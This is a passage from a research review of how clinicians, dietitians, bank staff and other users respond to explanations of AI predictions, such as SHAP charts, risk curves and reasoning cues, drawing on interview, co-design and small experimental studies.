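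The developers spent three days watching the clinicians work. When the clinicians disagreed about one baby, one of them replayed a ten-second clip three times, pointing and saying almost nothing, until her colleagues saw what she saw. The developers decided that the software should also direct clinicians to parts of the video. They added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk stretches and judge for themselves.

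With the third baby, the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and explained that a fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing without other signs. The software gave the eighth baby a 76% risk, while the clinicians considered the risk low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the baby's movements, in which the baby did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

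The developers had expected to need SHAP, Grad-CAM or a similar method. In interviews, several realized that they themselves had wanted to know how the model worked, because they felt responsible for its predictions. They had assumed that clinicians wanted the same, and the Zurich developers had made a similar assumption. Sporsem and colleagues propose that designers specify what users need in order to compare an output with their own assessment, and call these specifications "evaluative requirements."

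The graph shows when the predicted risk rose but not what in the video raised it. The clinicians themselves attributed the rise to the clenched fist, and nothing on the screen confirmed that the model had responded to it. Sporsem and colleagues warn of this "illusion of understanding." Clinicians may come to believe that the software reasons as they do and give its predictions too much weight. When a prediction differs from their own judgment, they may assume that they missed something, as the specialist did with the eighth baby.

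### Criticisms of the method

Like the interview studies, most of these projects relied on a few willing clinicians, usually at one hospital. Schor and colleagues acknowledge that their participants took part because they were interested in AI.

Sporsem and colleagues reply that a case study aims to understand one situation in depth and suggest ideas that others can test elsewhere, not to generalize broadly. This is a fair answer for a team that wants software to fit the work of a particular clinic. The five-second graph suits people who already replay videos together, and it is useful in Trondheim whether or not intensive care nurses would want one. The reply also means that readers can copy the procedure from these studies, but need to check whether the resulting screen suits their own work.

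Unequal power between clinicians is harder to address. Jung's team held separate sessions for nurses and physicians so that the physicians would not sway the nurses. But the physicians' session came first, and they objected so strongly to the if-then rule that the team never showed it to the nurses, who might well have shared the objection but had no chance to give their view.

Developers have even more control, since they decide what to build and which requests to leave out. Panigutti and colleagues considered the explanation method too technical to develop with health workers. The health workers could therefore influence how the screen presented the rules, but not whether the explanations should use rules. In the Trondheim study, two of the researchers were also informants, and one of them could profit from selling the software. The other two collected and analyzed the data to reduce the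 risk of bias, and the study discloses these interests.

Few of the teams tested whether their designs improve decisions. Barda and colleagues said they would report a study of their display's effect in a later publication. Jung's team plans experiments with patient cases. Panigutti's team measured how its first screen affected people's estimates, but only ten members of the team, none with a medical background, evaluated the redesign. They found it clearer, but that is not evidence that doctors would make better use of it.

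Even a team that doesn't need its findings to generalize needs to know whether the software helps in its own clinic. In Trondheim, that would mean waiting until each child is old enough for a firm diagnosis and then checking whether the clinicians' judgments were more accurate after they had seen the graph. Nine babies are too few for this, since about one in ten children in such screening programs turns out to have cerebral palsy.

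## Studies of clinicians using working systems

Most participants in the co-design projects were reacting to drafts. People who have used a tool for months can report which explanations they open and which they ignore, but few studies have asked them. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of how hospital staff see software that explains its output, excluding studies that only collected opinions before anyone had built a system. Only four of the 16 concerned software in routine hospital use, and one more tested a tool shortly before launch. The rest tested prototypes or nearly finished designs. The search ended in June 2024, and the 16 studies include Barda's project in Pittsburgh and Bienefeld's in Zurich, so the review's conclusions rest partly on theirs.

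In nine of the studies, clinicians wanted explanations to check the system's outputs. They compared the listed factors with what they knew about the patient, especially when a prediction looked odd. In a German study of kidney patients, doctors who could not follow the reason for a recommendation went back to their own assessment.

Clinicians in eight studies wanted information they could act on, and some searched the list of factors for ones they could change. "What you want are modifiable things," said one, who saw no use in a history of hypertension. Van Dort and colleagues point out that developers had not designed most of the models to guide such changes, and that a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found explanations in 64 studies,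 but most described the model in general, and few studies showed how an explanation would change what a clinician does.

Users differed in how much they wanted to know about the model itself. Participants in two studies cared only about the output and the values behind it. In two others, some also wanted to know how the model worked in general. In one of these, participants who knew more about predictive modeling wanted more information, as the IBM designers had reported of users with a background in AI.

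These counts show how many studies recorded a remark, not how many clinicians agreed with it. Some of the studies were not mainly about explanations, so a topic may be missing from a study because nobody asked about it.

### Difficulty with SHAP plots

Van Dort and colleagues write that five of the studies used SHAP and that clinicians in four of them had trouble understanding it. The complaints are more useful than the exact ratio, which is unreliable because the review's table lists SHAP in seven studies and one of the complaints it quotes comes from a study outside the five.

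In that study, four clinicians looked at plots from a model that predicts which sepsis patients need intensive care. They found the SHAP plots "confusing and not really self-explaining" and complained that there were too many dots. They had probably seen the standard summary plot, which has a row for each input and, in each row, a dot for every patient. That plot is a global explanation, which summarizes the model's behavior across many patients, while a clinician at the bedside is thinking about one.

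Negative percentages and percentages that did not add up to 100 also confused clinicians who tested a dashboard for predicting complications after surgery. SHAP can produce both, because its contributions can be negative and add up to the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk.

Participants' suggestions included whole-number percentages, factors sorted by contribution, and line graphs for trends. One wanted to hide every factor that contributed less than 1%. The remaining bars would then no longer add up to the prediction, so the designer would need to add a bar for the combined contribution of the hidden factors.

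Much of the difficulty of reading SHAP plots probably comes from the type of plot and the number of inputs. The Dutch clinicians in Röber's interviews liked a SHAP bar chart because they could take it in at a glance. The chart covered one patient and only five inputs.

A readable chart can be of little use if the clinician has nothing to compare it with. A Portuguese team showed ten clinicians several explanations of seizure predictions, including SHAP, but could not identify a preferred one. Van Dort and colleagues suspect this is because doctors know little about what happens in the brain before a seizure.

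Most of the ten oncologists who tested a tool for predicting lung cancer recurrence found its example-based explanations confusing. They felt the software was just retrieving similar records without showing how the model had analyzed the data. Physicians who tested a COVID-19 tool for chest X-rays wrongly assumed that the vital signs and laboratory values on the screen had contributed to the X-ray score.

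### A sepsis warning system

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the US. All had used a sepsis warning system called TREWS for at least six months. After an alert, a page in the patient's record listed the measurements the model used, with their values, and starred the most important ones. To assign the stars, the software replaced each value with the population average and recorded how much the predicted risk changed. The stars did not show whether a value had raised or lowered the predicted risk, or by how much.

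Clinicians had little time to explore this feature. None fully understood the model, and some thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

The clinicians' trust came mainly from experience with the system and from other people. They had seen how it behaved with different kinds of patients, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and some had read how the developers validated it. They could also question the developers about design choices. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. This was also the main concern of the Dutch clinicians Mingels interviewed.

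Clinicians still checked the alerts, but by examining the patient. The developers had made this easier by delaying each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. With earlier alerts, clinicians would have less to examine, and the listed factors might matter more. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial evidence or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Henry and colleagues do not report any clinician suggesting a better explanation.

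The system's track record also gave clinicians reason to respond to its alerts. Across five hospitals, they evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. If false alarms had been much more common, staff might have wanted more help telling correct alerts from false ones.

The study covers one hospital where staff had taken up the system unusually well, and its author affiliations include Bayesian Health, the company whose sepsis model the FDA cleared in 2026. It is also hard to tell whether clinicians neglected the stars because they did not need an explanation or because the stars explained so little. Henry and colleagues call for research on quicker ways to communicate feature importance.

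### A malnutrition score

At the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, software called MUST-Plus calculates a daily malnutrition risk score between 0 and 1 for each patient, and dietitians use the scores to decide whom to see first. The model combines 53 inputs, according to *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024). When dietitians hover over a score, they see a list of the factors that contributed most to it, often including body mass index, age and albumin, a blood protein.

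Besculides, Mazumdar and colleagues interviewed 17 of the 46 dietitians who used the score (*Implementing a Machine Learning Screening Tool for Malnutrition*, 2023). Many opened the list when they doubted a score, and it often helped them understand unexpectedly extreme scores. Others did not use the list.

The list was useful for this because the dietitians knew where the model tended to go wrong. BMI means little for someone who has lost a leg, for example, and a transplant can lower a patient's platelet count without any malnutrition. The dietitians also thought it was outdated to assume that low albumin always means malnutrition. When one of these factors is at the top of the list, a dietitian has a specific reason to doubt the score.

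Recognizing an error did not always save work. Some dietitians wanted more freedom to override the score instead of having to see every patient it marked as high risk. A better list would not have helped them, because they lacked permission to act on it.

The dietitians also had questions they could not answer from the list. They asked what had changed between the two versions of the model, whether albumin and platelets carried the same weight, and whether the model learned from the diagnoses they entered. The art historians who thought aloud for Sipos and colleagues had asked similar questions about updates and learning. The dietitians also asked what exactly determines a high score. That depends partly on the cutoff, which ranges from 0.44 to 0.58 depending on the hospital, so a score of 0.5 counts as high at some sites and not at others.

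Some dietitians believed that the list always contained the same factors in a different order. Supervisors who had learned about the tool from the data scientists understood it better than the staff they then trained. So better training may answer general questions about the model more effectively than a better screen would.

Dietitians' trust in the score as a whole depended more on its track record. They estimated that between 50% and 70% of the patients it flagged were malnourished, and those who had used both versions were grateful that the second raised fewer false alarms. Rahman and colleagues had predicted that explanations would matter less as people got used to a tool. The dietitians' habits partly support this prediction. They valued the score because of their experience with it, but many still opened the list when a score surprised them.

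### A deterioration score

*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers in a US health system that used a score to predict which inpatients would get worse. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a review of AI decision support in practice, their trust depended on how understandable and accurate the score seemed. They also considered the evidence behind it, whether they could act on it, and whether it was fair to different patients. Nurses and prescribers largely agreed, although understanding the score affected their trust in somewhat different ways.

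This gives explanation a larger role than it had at the TREWS hospital. The difference may come partly from the interviews. Henry and colleagues drew their themes from the transcripts, whereas Schwartz and colleagues began with a published framework in which understandability and accuracy lead to trust, and aimed in part to confirm it. People who are thinking about whether understanding matters to them will probably say it does.

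Experience and outside evidence also mattered here. One participant trusted the tool more when it was more accurate, and another would have been more inclined to use it after seeing a peer-reviewed study. A third noted that the hospital's records were not always up to date. A list of factors would reveal outdated values only if it showed when staff had recorded each one.

### Reasoning cues in sepsis treatment

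For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the members. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis patients from a research database. Each physician had a different AI screen for each of three patients and no AI for the fourth. The physicians mainly had to decide how much fluid to give, whether to give vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and whether to remove excess fluid with diuretics.

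The software found the 100 most similar patients in the database and derived everything on the screen from their records. Sivaraman and colleagues call each piece of this information a reasoning cue. They wanted to know how each cue affected a physician's thinking, as well as whether she accepted the advice.

| Cue | What the screen showed | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | Up to three features that the patient most clearly shared with similar patients | None that the researchers could see |
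| Unusual features | The features that differed most from those of similar patients | Physicians looked again at contradictory signs |
| Risk score | The share of similar patients who died, or who later received vasopressors | A high or low score raised confidence; a middling one encouraged a small trial treatment to learn more |
| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients on a given plan had a different risk from the others | A difference could decide between two plans; no difference reassured physicians that either was reasonable |
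| Common action | How often similar patients had received a plan | A common plan reassured physicians; a rare one made some reconsider |
| Consensus action | Whether more than 60% of similar patients had received the same plan | A consensus settled some choices; its absence suggested there was no single right answer |
| Plan mention | A treatment plan, with or without data in its favor | Physicians considered options they might have overlooked |
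| Recommended plan | A plan presented as the best | Physicians adopted it if it fitted their view, and otherwise adjusted or rejected it |

Merely mentioning a treatment had a surprisingly large effect on whether physicians considered it. Every AI screen for one patient, a man in his seventies with worsening breathing, mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw such a screen, 12 considered diuretics and 9 of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The numbers are small, but mentioning a bad treatment might have had the same effect.

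Unusual features had a different effect. For a woman in her sixties, the software pointed out a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan had shown no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this cue looked for further evidence and concluded that the disease had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who planned her treatment without AI gave more than a liter.

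Clinicians wanted different things from the software depending on whether a guideline covered the decision. Guidelines and hospital policy call for prompt treatment when clinicians first suspect sepsis, and one clinician thought that delay at that point did much more harm than overtreatment. New information was unlikely to change what they did. They wanted the software to confirm that they were following the guideline, and one suggested a tool for people who had not memorized it.

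Guidelines help less in deciding how much fluid to give, or which treatment to withdraw first as a patient recovers. Doctors differ widely on these decisions, and one called a specialized unit an "evidence-free zone." For these decisions, participants wanted what one called "true data," concrete figures from studies or similar patients that showed how the plans differed. They were less receptive to a recommendation alone because they doubted that the software had considered everything that made the patient complex.

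Physicians want this kind of help only when they think a case is complex. Sivaraman and colleagues chose all four patients for their complexity, but many participants thought some were straightforward. The researchers suggest showing what most other clinicians did, since this led some physicians to question their first choice.

The "true data" can mislead, despite the participants' enthusiasm for them. Doctors withdraw vasopressors from patients who are recovering, so similar patients without vasopressors will tend to do better even if stopping the drugs early is dangerous. One participant was surprised that stopping both fluids and vasopressors had the best predicted outcome, but soon reasoned that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure. The difference could also have arisen because doctors had stopped treatment for healthier patients, and nothing on the screen could distinguish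 the two explanations.

### Specialty and experience

AICare, a system used at hospitals in China, follows patients over many visits. Its screen shows a curve of predicted risk over time, a list of factors ranked by importance, a short summary written by a language model, and a comparison with other patients. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui et al., 2026) reports a test of AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and trainees. Those in nephrology judged whether patients with kidney failure would die within a year, and those in obstetrics judged the risk of preterm birth. Each assessed ten past cases in a quiet office, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the record.

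| Group | Participants | Usefulness (0–100) | Ease of use (0–100) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrology, regional hospital | 8 | 85 | 72 | 5.5 |
| Nephrology, national hospital | 5 | 79 | 56 | 5.1 |
| Obstetrics, national hospital | 3 | 67 | 55 | 4.4 |

The obstetricians rated AICare lowest on all three measures, partly because their decisions depend on the week of pregnancy. One obstetrician wanted to see the risk at particular points, such as 28 or 34 weeks, and found the written advice poorly suited to practice. The timeline also had to show weeks of pregnancy for obstetrics and calendar dates for nephrology.

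But specialty is only one possible explanation for the gap. The obstetric model was less accurate than the nephrology model (AUC 0.74 versus 0.90), and people may have trusted the better model more. The two groups at the national hospital hardly differed on ease of use, while the difference between the hospitals was large.

Zhu and colleagues also compared screen recordings of nine senior and three junior staff. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve more often, on average 2.1 times against 0.6, and switched more often between past trends and current values. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the seniors were testing the software's logic, while the juniors used its summary to organize their own analysis. The interviews partly support this. One chief physician described using the tool as "a process of verification and comparison," and a resident said he looked first at the overall curve.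 However, several participants found the curve messy or overwhelming when it showed many measurements at once, so the seniors may have made some of their extra inspections just to read it.

A reason that differed from the clinician's own could be useful if it was plausible. One nephrologist usually watched albumin and potassium. When AICare emphasized sodium and parathyroid hormone, she said it had "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the literature. Implausible reasons quickly destroyed trust. One chief physician distrusted a high ranking for cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, because it contradicted what she knew. Another objected that the written summary cited digestive disease as a factor when the record showed the patient had none. She could not have caught this error if the software had shown only a risk score.

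AICare reduced participants' reported workload from 47 to 42 on a 100-point scale and raised their confidence from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy only for the eight participants at the regional hospital, who were right in 29 of 40 cases with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that AICare raised confidence is firmer than the evidence that it improved accuracy.

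The seniors in this group improved from 14 to 20 correct answers out of 25, and the juniors fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. This is consistent with the worry that less experienced staff follow wrong advice more readily, but the numbers are far too small to establish it. The labels are also doubtful, because Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with up to five years' experience and count three at this hospital, but their list of participants includes only one.

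### Recorded behavior and the quality of decisions

The studies of the three deployed tools relied on interviews, so the participants had real experience but described their habits from memory. A log of how often dietitians opened the list of factors would be better evidence than their own accounts. The two 2026 studies recorded behavior as it happened, which matters most when people do not notice an influence or do not admit it. Participants in the sepsis study often agreed with a cue but denied that it had affected their decision. A physician who considers diuretics after seeing them on the screen may sincerely believe she would have thought of them anyway, and only the comparison with physicians who had no AI suggests otherwise.

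Neither study shows that decisions improved. Sivaraman and colleagues did not try to measure the quality of the plans, and nobody can know how the four patients would have fared under a different plan. Changes in trust do not show that decisions improved either. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used people's own ratings, and only six measured whether trust matched how well the AI performed. Strong and colleagues warn that higher reported trust is not evidence that clinicians rely on AI when they should.

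Zhu and colleagues knew what had happened to their patients, but the plain summary left out both the prediction and the explanation, so even a clear gain in accuracy would not have shown which of the two had helped. A controlled experiment can separate their effects, and one on sepsis has recruited 228 physicians.

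## Explanation needs in other tasks

Most of the evidence on explanation needs comes from patient care, where the users usually change along with the task. A pathologist and an intensive care nurse make different decisions, but they also differ in training, software and working conditions, and any of these differences could explain why they ask for different things. Adding studies from other fields does not solve the problem, because each field has its own users. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, found that most earlier reviews had covered a single field. Their own review combined 58 studies of users from ten fields, but it could not compare the same people across tasks either. Giving the same people several tasks is a better way to test how the task affects explanation needs.

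### The same people with different tasks

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 adults in the Vancouver area without technical knowledge of AI to imagine using AI in one or more of four situations: finding out the price of a house they were selling, checking their own risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, or preparing for a biology exam with a tool that recognizes birds. In each situation, participants had several possible reasons for wanting an explanation, such as disagreeing with the AI or wanting to lower their risk of diabetes.

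Participants first said what they would want to know. The researchers then gave them cards showing 12 kinds of content, including feature importance, similar cases, counterfactuals, rules and accuracy figures. For each reason, participants picked and ranked the cards that would help, and could draw new ones.

Feature importance was popular throughout. Everyone understood it, and participants chose it 143 times out of a possible 248. Other cards were more useful in some situations than in others.

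| Content | Where participants found it useful | Where it caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Raising the price of a house, lowering the risk of diabetes | Learning to tell similar birds apart, where it could cause confusion |
| Decision tree | Telling similar birds apart | Explaining a house price to family |
| Similar cases | Comparing photos of birds | Comparing patients, which meant reading their records |
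| Accuracy figures | Deciding whether to trust the software | Finding out why the car had slowed down |

Most of these entries rest on remarks by a few people, who sometimes contradicted themselves. One participant said the counterfactual helped them remember the differences between two birds, but also that it would make them remember the wrong thing.

When the AI agreed with participants, some were content with the prediction alone, but when it disagreed, most wanted to know why, and many asked for a list of the most important features. The clinicians in Toronto had also wanted to compare the model's reasons with their own when the two differed.

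In the diabetes situation, participants described what they would show their family and their doctor. They asked for a wide range of content, but Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two audiences. According to Miller, people fit explanations to their listeners in conversation, but these participants may not have known what a doctor would need.

The tasks and the reasons overlapped too much for the study to separate them. Only the house and diabetes situations included wanting a better outcome, and only the bird situation included telling similar cases apart. Counterfactuals may therefore have served different purposes because participants' goals differed, regardless of the subject. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the task, the goal, the user and the card design. Some participants chose a card because they liked a feature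 printed on it. The study shows that one person's preferences can change, but it provides weaker evidence about what changes them.

### What the user can change

Participants who wanted to lower their risk of diabetes looked for factors they could control and ignored age, much as clinicians had. This made them prone to misreading feature importance. One saw that body weight was more important to the prediction than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. But feature importance does not show what would improve a person's health, and exercise may also affect weight. Jin and colleagues suggest warning users about this, but users would still not know which change would work.

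For *Help Me Help the AI*, researchers interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin in the summer of 2022. Merlin is an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, and users can help it by taking better photos. The researchers chose people with varying knowledge of birds and of AI. All of them wanted information that would help them work with the app, such as when it tends to fail, how confident it is, and which part of a recording contains the bird it has named.

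The researchers then showed them invented explanations of three real identifications. Participants described four uses for them:

- Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves.
- Seven wanted to judge when to trust the app.
- Four wanted to find out how to give it better photos or recordings.
- Three, who all had extensive experience with AI, wanted to give the developers more detailed feedback.

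These uses led to complaints that a clinician might not make. A heatmap that covered the whole bird did not help someone learning which markings to look for. One participant asked about the heatmaps, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Programmers in Sun and colleagues' workshops had a similar interest, because they also supplied the input and could try again.

Fourteen of the 20 bird watchers preferred an explanation that matched parts of the bird in their photo, such as its head or wing, with the same parts in photos the Merlin app had learned from, which is how bird watchers teach each other. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's model and did not know whether it compares parts. Two participants questioned how faithful such explanations would be to the model. Faithfulness matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the app failed or how to take a photo it will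 recognize, but less to someone who only wants a lesson on markings, provided the lesson is correct. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach learners the wrong thing.

### Planning weeks ahead

Hospital staff also make decisions that are not about individual patients. Ward managers usually draw up nurses' shifts four to ten weeks in advance, so they have far more time than a nurse responding to an alarm. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days, and suggests changes to an existing plan. After a co-design session with an experienced planner, the team grouped the hourly forecasts by early, late and night shift.

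Sixteen hospital staff tested the prototype: 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. They used three versions of the forecast. One showed only a line, another added a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain, and the last added a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for wrong or missed days.

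| Measure | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days when the plan needed changing | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the most certain forecasts of care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the least certain forecasts of absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Participants could use the forecast but not the information about its uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the uncertainty band instead of its width, even when a note explained how to read it. The band also reduced their confidence. Showing past forecasts may have restored some of that confidence, but the difference could be due to chance, and participants always saw that version last, after more practice.

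Lower confidence is appropriate when a planner learns that a forecast is uncertain. But these participants often did not know which forecasts were uncertain, and their confidence was unrelated to how well they answered the questions.

The planners wanted more practical information about uncertainty than the band gave them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another wondered why the software could predict absences accurately on some days but not on others. Nine wanted more explanation of the forecasts, such as why the software had picked out a particular date. One planner would use the band to schedule extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting such advice on the screen.

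A screen could give that advice without explaining why the forecast was uncertain. Such an explanation might be impossible, because some variation in sick leave is unpredictable. In the prototype, the uncertainty had no real explanation, because the researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the test.

The suggested changes to the shift plan came with or without short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing." Most people who looked at the reasons found them useful, but participants accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way, with the same confidence. Eye tracking showed that, with reasons on the screen, participants spent a smaller share of their time looking at the plan (65% instead of 73%) and a larger share on the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect the reasons reassured people instead of helping them check the advice. That is plausible, but the experiment does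 not show whether the accepted suggestions were good.

The planners had extra time but showed little interest in detail. Several found the forecasts or the reasons too crowded, and three did not notice the reasons. This is weak evidence about time pressure itself, because nobody compared the same planners with and without a deadline. But it suggests that a slower task does not by itself justify a longer explanation.

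### Experts and beginners

Expertise can mean knowledge of AI or knowledge of the task, and the bird app study included people with varying amounts of both. In a survey based on the XAI Question Bank, participants were curious about nearly everything or thought they already knew the answer. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said they would not go far out of their way. One of the less curious participants wanted the app to keep its "mystique." The most willing to make an effort were three people who develop AI systems and three who were especially keen on birds.

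Ticking a question on a survey takes almost no effort, so people will tick questions about more technical detail than they would read. Users' curiosity about the app's model also depended on their interest in birds, so a designer who considered only their knowledge of AI would have missed some people who wanted detail.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces about AI systems they had used for at least three months. Six were doctors who used AI to read scans or support diagnoses. They reported that experts want short signals that quickly support or challenge their own judgment, while trainees need fuller explanations to learn how to think through a case. One radiologist complained that the software treated everyone alike, and designed one explanation for experts and another for trainees. He also wanted to know when a scan's quality,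 such as the thickness of its slices, might make the AI less reliable. Such a warning would be short, but developers would need to know a lot about where their model fails to provide it.

None of the six is listed as a trainee, so the evidence on trainees' needs comes from doctors describing other people or remembering their own training. The nurse scheduling study has similar secondhand evidence. An experienced planner saw little use in a warning that a forecast was uncertain, and others thought the forecasts or the reasons would mainly help beginners. Participants' scheduling experience was not significantly related to their ratings of the prototype.

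However, among the hospital staff who tested AICare in China, seniors examined the risk curve in more detail than juniors did. Perhaps experts want a short signal when they are deciding whether to look further, and detail once they have decided to check. Trainees may need medical teaching more than an explanation of the model. If the model relies on a correlation that is useful for prediction but medically meaningless, they will learn nothing about medicine from a longer explanation of its reasoning.

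### Who has to answer for the decision

Lee and colleagues also interviewed five bank employees and five people whose work was organized or guided by software. They describe three roles for AI. As an assistant, it advises a worker who makes the decision. As an arbiter, it makes a decision that a worker has to explain to someone else. As a manager, it sets the course of action that workers are expected to follow.

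The bank employees used software that approved or refused loans. A refusal might come with only the message "refer with caution," which the employee then had to explain to the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. The employees wanted to know which factors had led to the refusal and what the customer could change to get a different result. A counterfactual explanation would meet this need if the customer could make the change and the bank would honor it.

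An explanation would have been less useful when the employees thought the decision itself was wrong. Two of them described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or natural disasters, but the employees had little opportunity to record these circumstances in the software or change its result. Like the dietitians in New York who could not override a misleading malnutrition score, they needed the power to correct the result more than a better explanation.

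People whose work was organized by software asked about patterns over time. At a multinational chain, one worker wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar and whether the software was really assigning stations by speed. To find out, the worker would need to see the criteria and how the software had distributed work over several weeks, not just an explanation of one morning's assignment. Other people had to justify their decisions only if they rejected the software's suggestion. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending." People in that position need reasons against the recommendation as well as reasons for it, because accepting it is already easier.

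Workers in public services can have more than one audience. Lee and colleagues compare the bank employees with frontline staff in social services, who also stand between an institution's decision and the people it affects. In child welfare, for example, a worker might use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report about a family. She would need to check the score against what she knew about the family, her supervisor might want to know why she had departed from it, and the parents might want to dispute the facts behind it. A single list of factors is unlikely to meet all three needs.

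### Separating the role from the field

In the workplace interviews, each role was found mainly in one field, with assistants in health care, arbiters in banking, and managers in scheduling, hiring and similar work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether the workers' needs came from the role, the field or both. Doctors, for example, may want to check an AI's reasoning because they make the final decision, or because medical training teaches them to.

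Nurse scheduling could help test whether explanation needs depend on a person's role. The software is an assistant to the ward manager, who can reject each suggestion, but it may be closer to a manager for a nurse who has to work the resulting shifts. Because both work in the same hospital and would be asking about the same plan, a difference in what they want explained would be easier to attribute to their roles. For example, nurses might want to know whether weekend shifts were shared fairly over several months, while ward managers might want to know why the software moved one shift. The test would be imperfect, because ward managers also have more scheduling experience.

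Rollwagen and colleagues interviewed both groups but had only four nurses, too few for a reliable comparison. Participants raised concerns that go beyond any single suggestion. Some wanted the software to take colleagues' wishes into account, and one worried that the hospital might use the software's optimized plans to justify cutting staff. Staff could not judge that risk from the model's reasons for a shift change, because they would need to know what the hospital intended to do with the plans.

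## Controlled experiments on what an explanation contains

Interviews and workshops record what people say they want from an explanation. Testing whether the explanation improves their decisions requires an experiment that records those decisions, but many experiments record only ratings, such as which explanation people prefer, how clear they find it and how much they trust it.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

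In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, five specializing in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. A model predicted whether a patient who came to the emergency department with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each clinician saw ten real cases, each with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that approximated the model for similar patients, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on each other. After each case, the clinicians chose the explanation they found most suitable.

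The infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while the emergency physicians chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36%. One emergency physician, thinking aloud during the test, liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors work through in their heads.

This fits the idea that an explanation should suit the setting, but the evidence is weak, with only five people per specialty. The clinicians also rated how clear and how helpful each explanation was, and these ratings differed significantly between specialties only for the Bayesian network. Two clinicians rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement, so personal taste may matter as much as specialty.

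The clinicians' agreement with the software is more worrying. Each saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones and knew that some would be wrong, yet on average they agreed with 86%. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. "Wrong" means the prediction differed from what doctors had originally decided, and some of these cases were probably borderline. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, and the clinicians looked at all three explanations before saying whether they agreed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the explanations caused the agreement, or whether the popular SHAP chart did more harm than the tree.

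In Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), *Bridging the Trust Gap*, 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared three displays of a pregnant woman's predicted risk. One showed little more than the score, one showed SHAP values, and a hybrid combined SHAP values with if-then rules and the patient's measurements. They preferred the hybrid in 30 of 42 responses (71.4%). The majority was smaller for the high-risk patient, for whom eight chose the hybrid and six chose SHAP alone.

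The hybrid contained everything in the SHAP display and more, so the survey does not show which addition participants liked. Participants rated the clarity of the explanations at only about 3 out of 5. The most influential input in the model was a synthetic score for regional access to health care, which the researchers had added to the patients' data. A preference for a display is not evidence that it should include such a factor. Yesmin and colleagues did not ask participants to make any decisions about the patients.

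### Accuracy with and without explanations

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the prediction alone, which the AICare test did not do.

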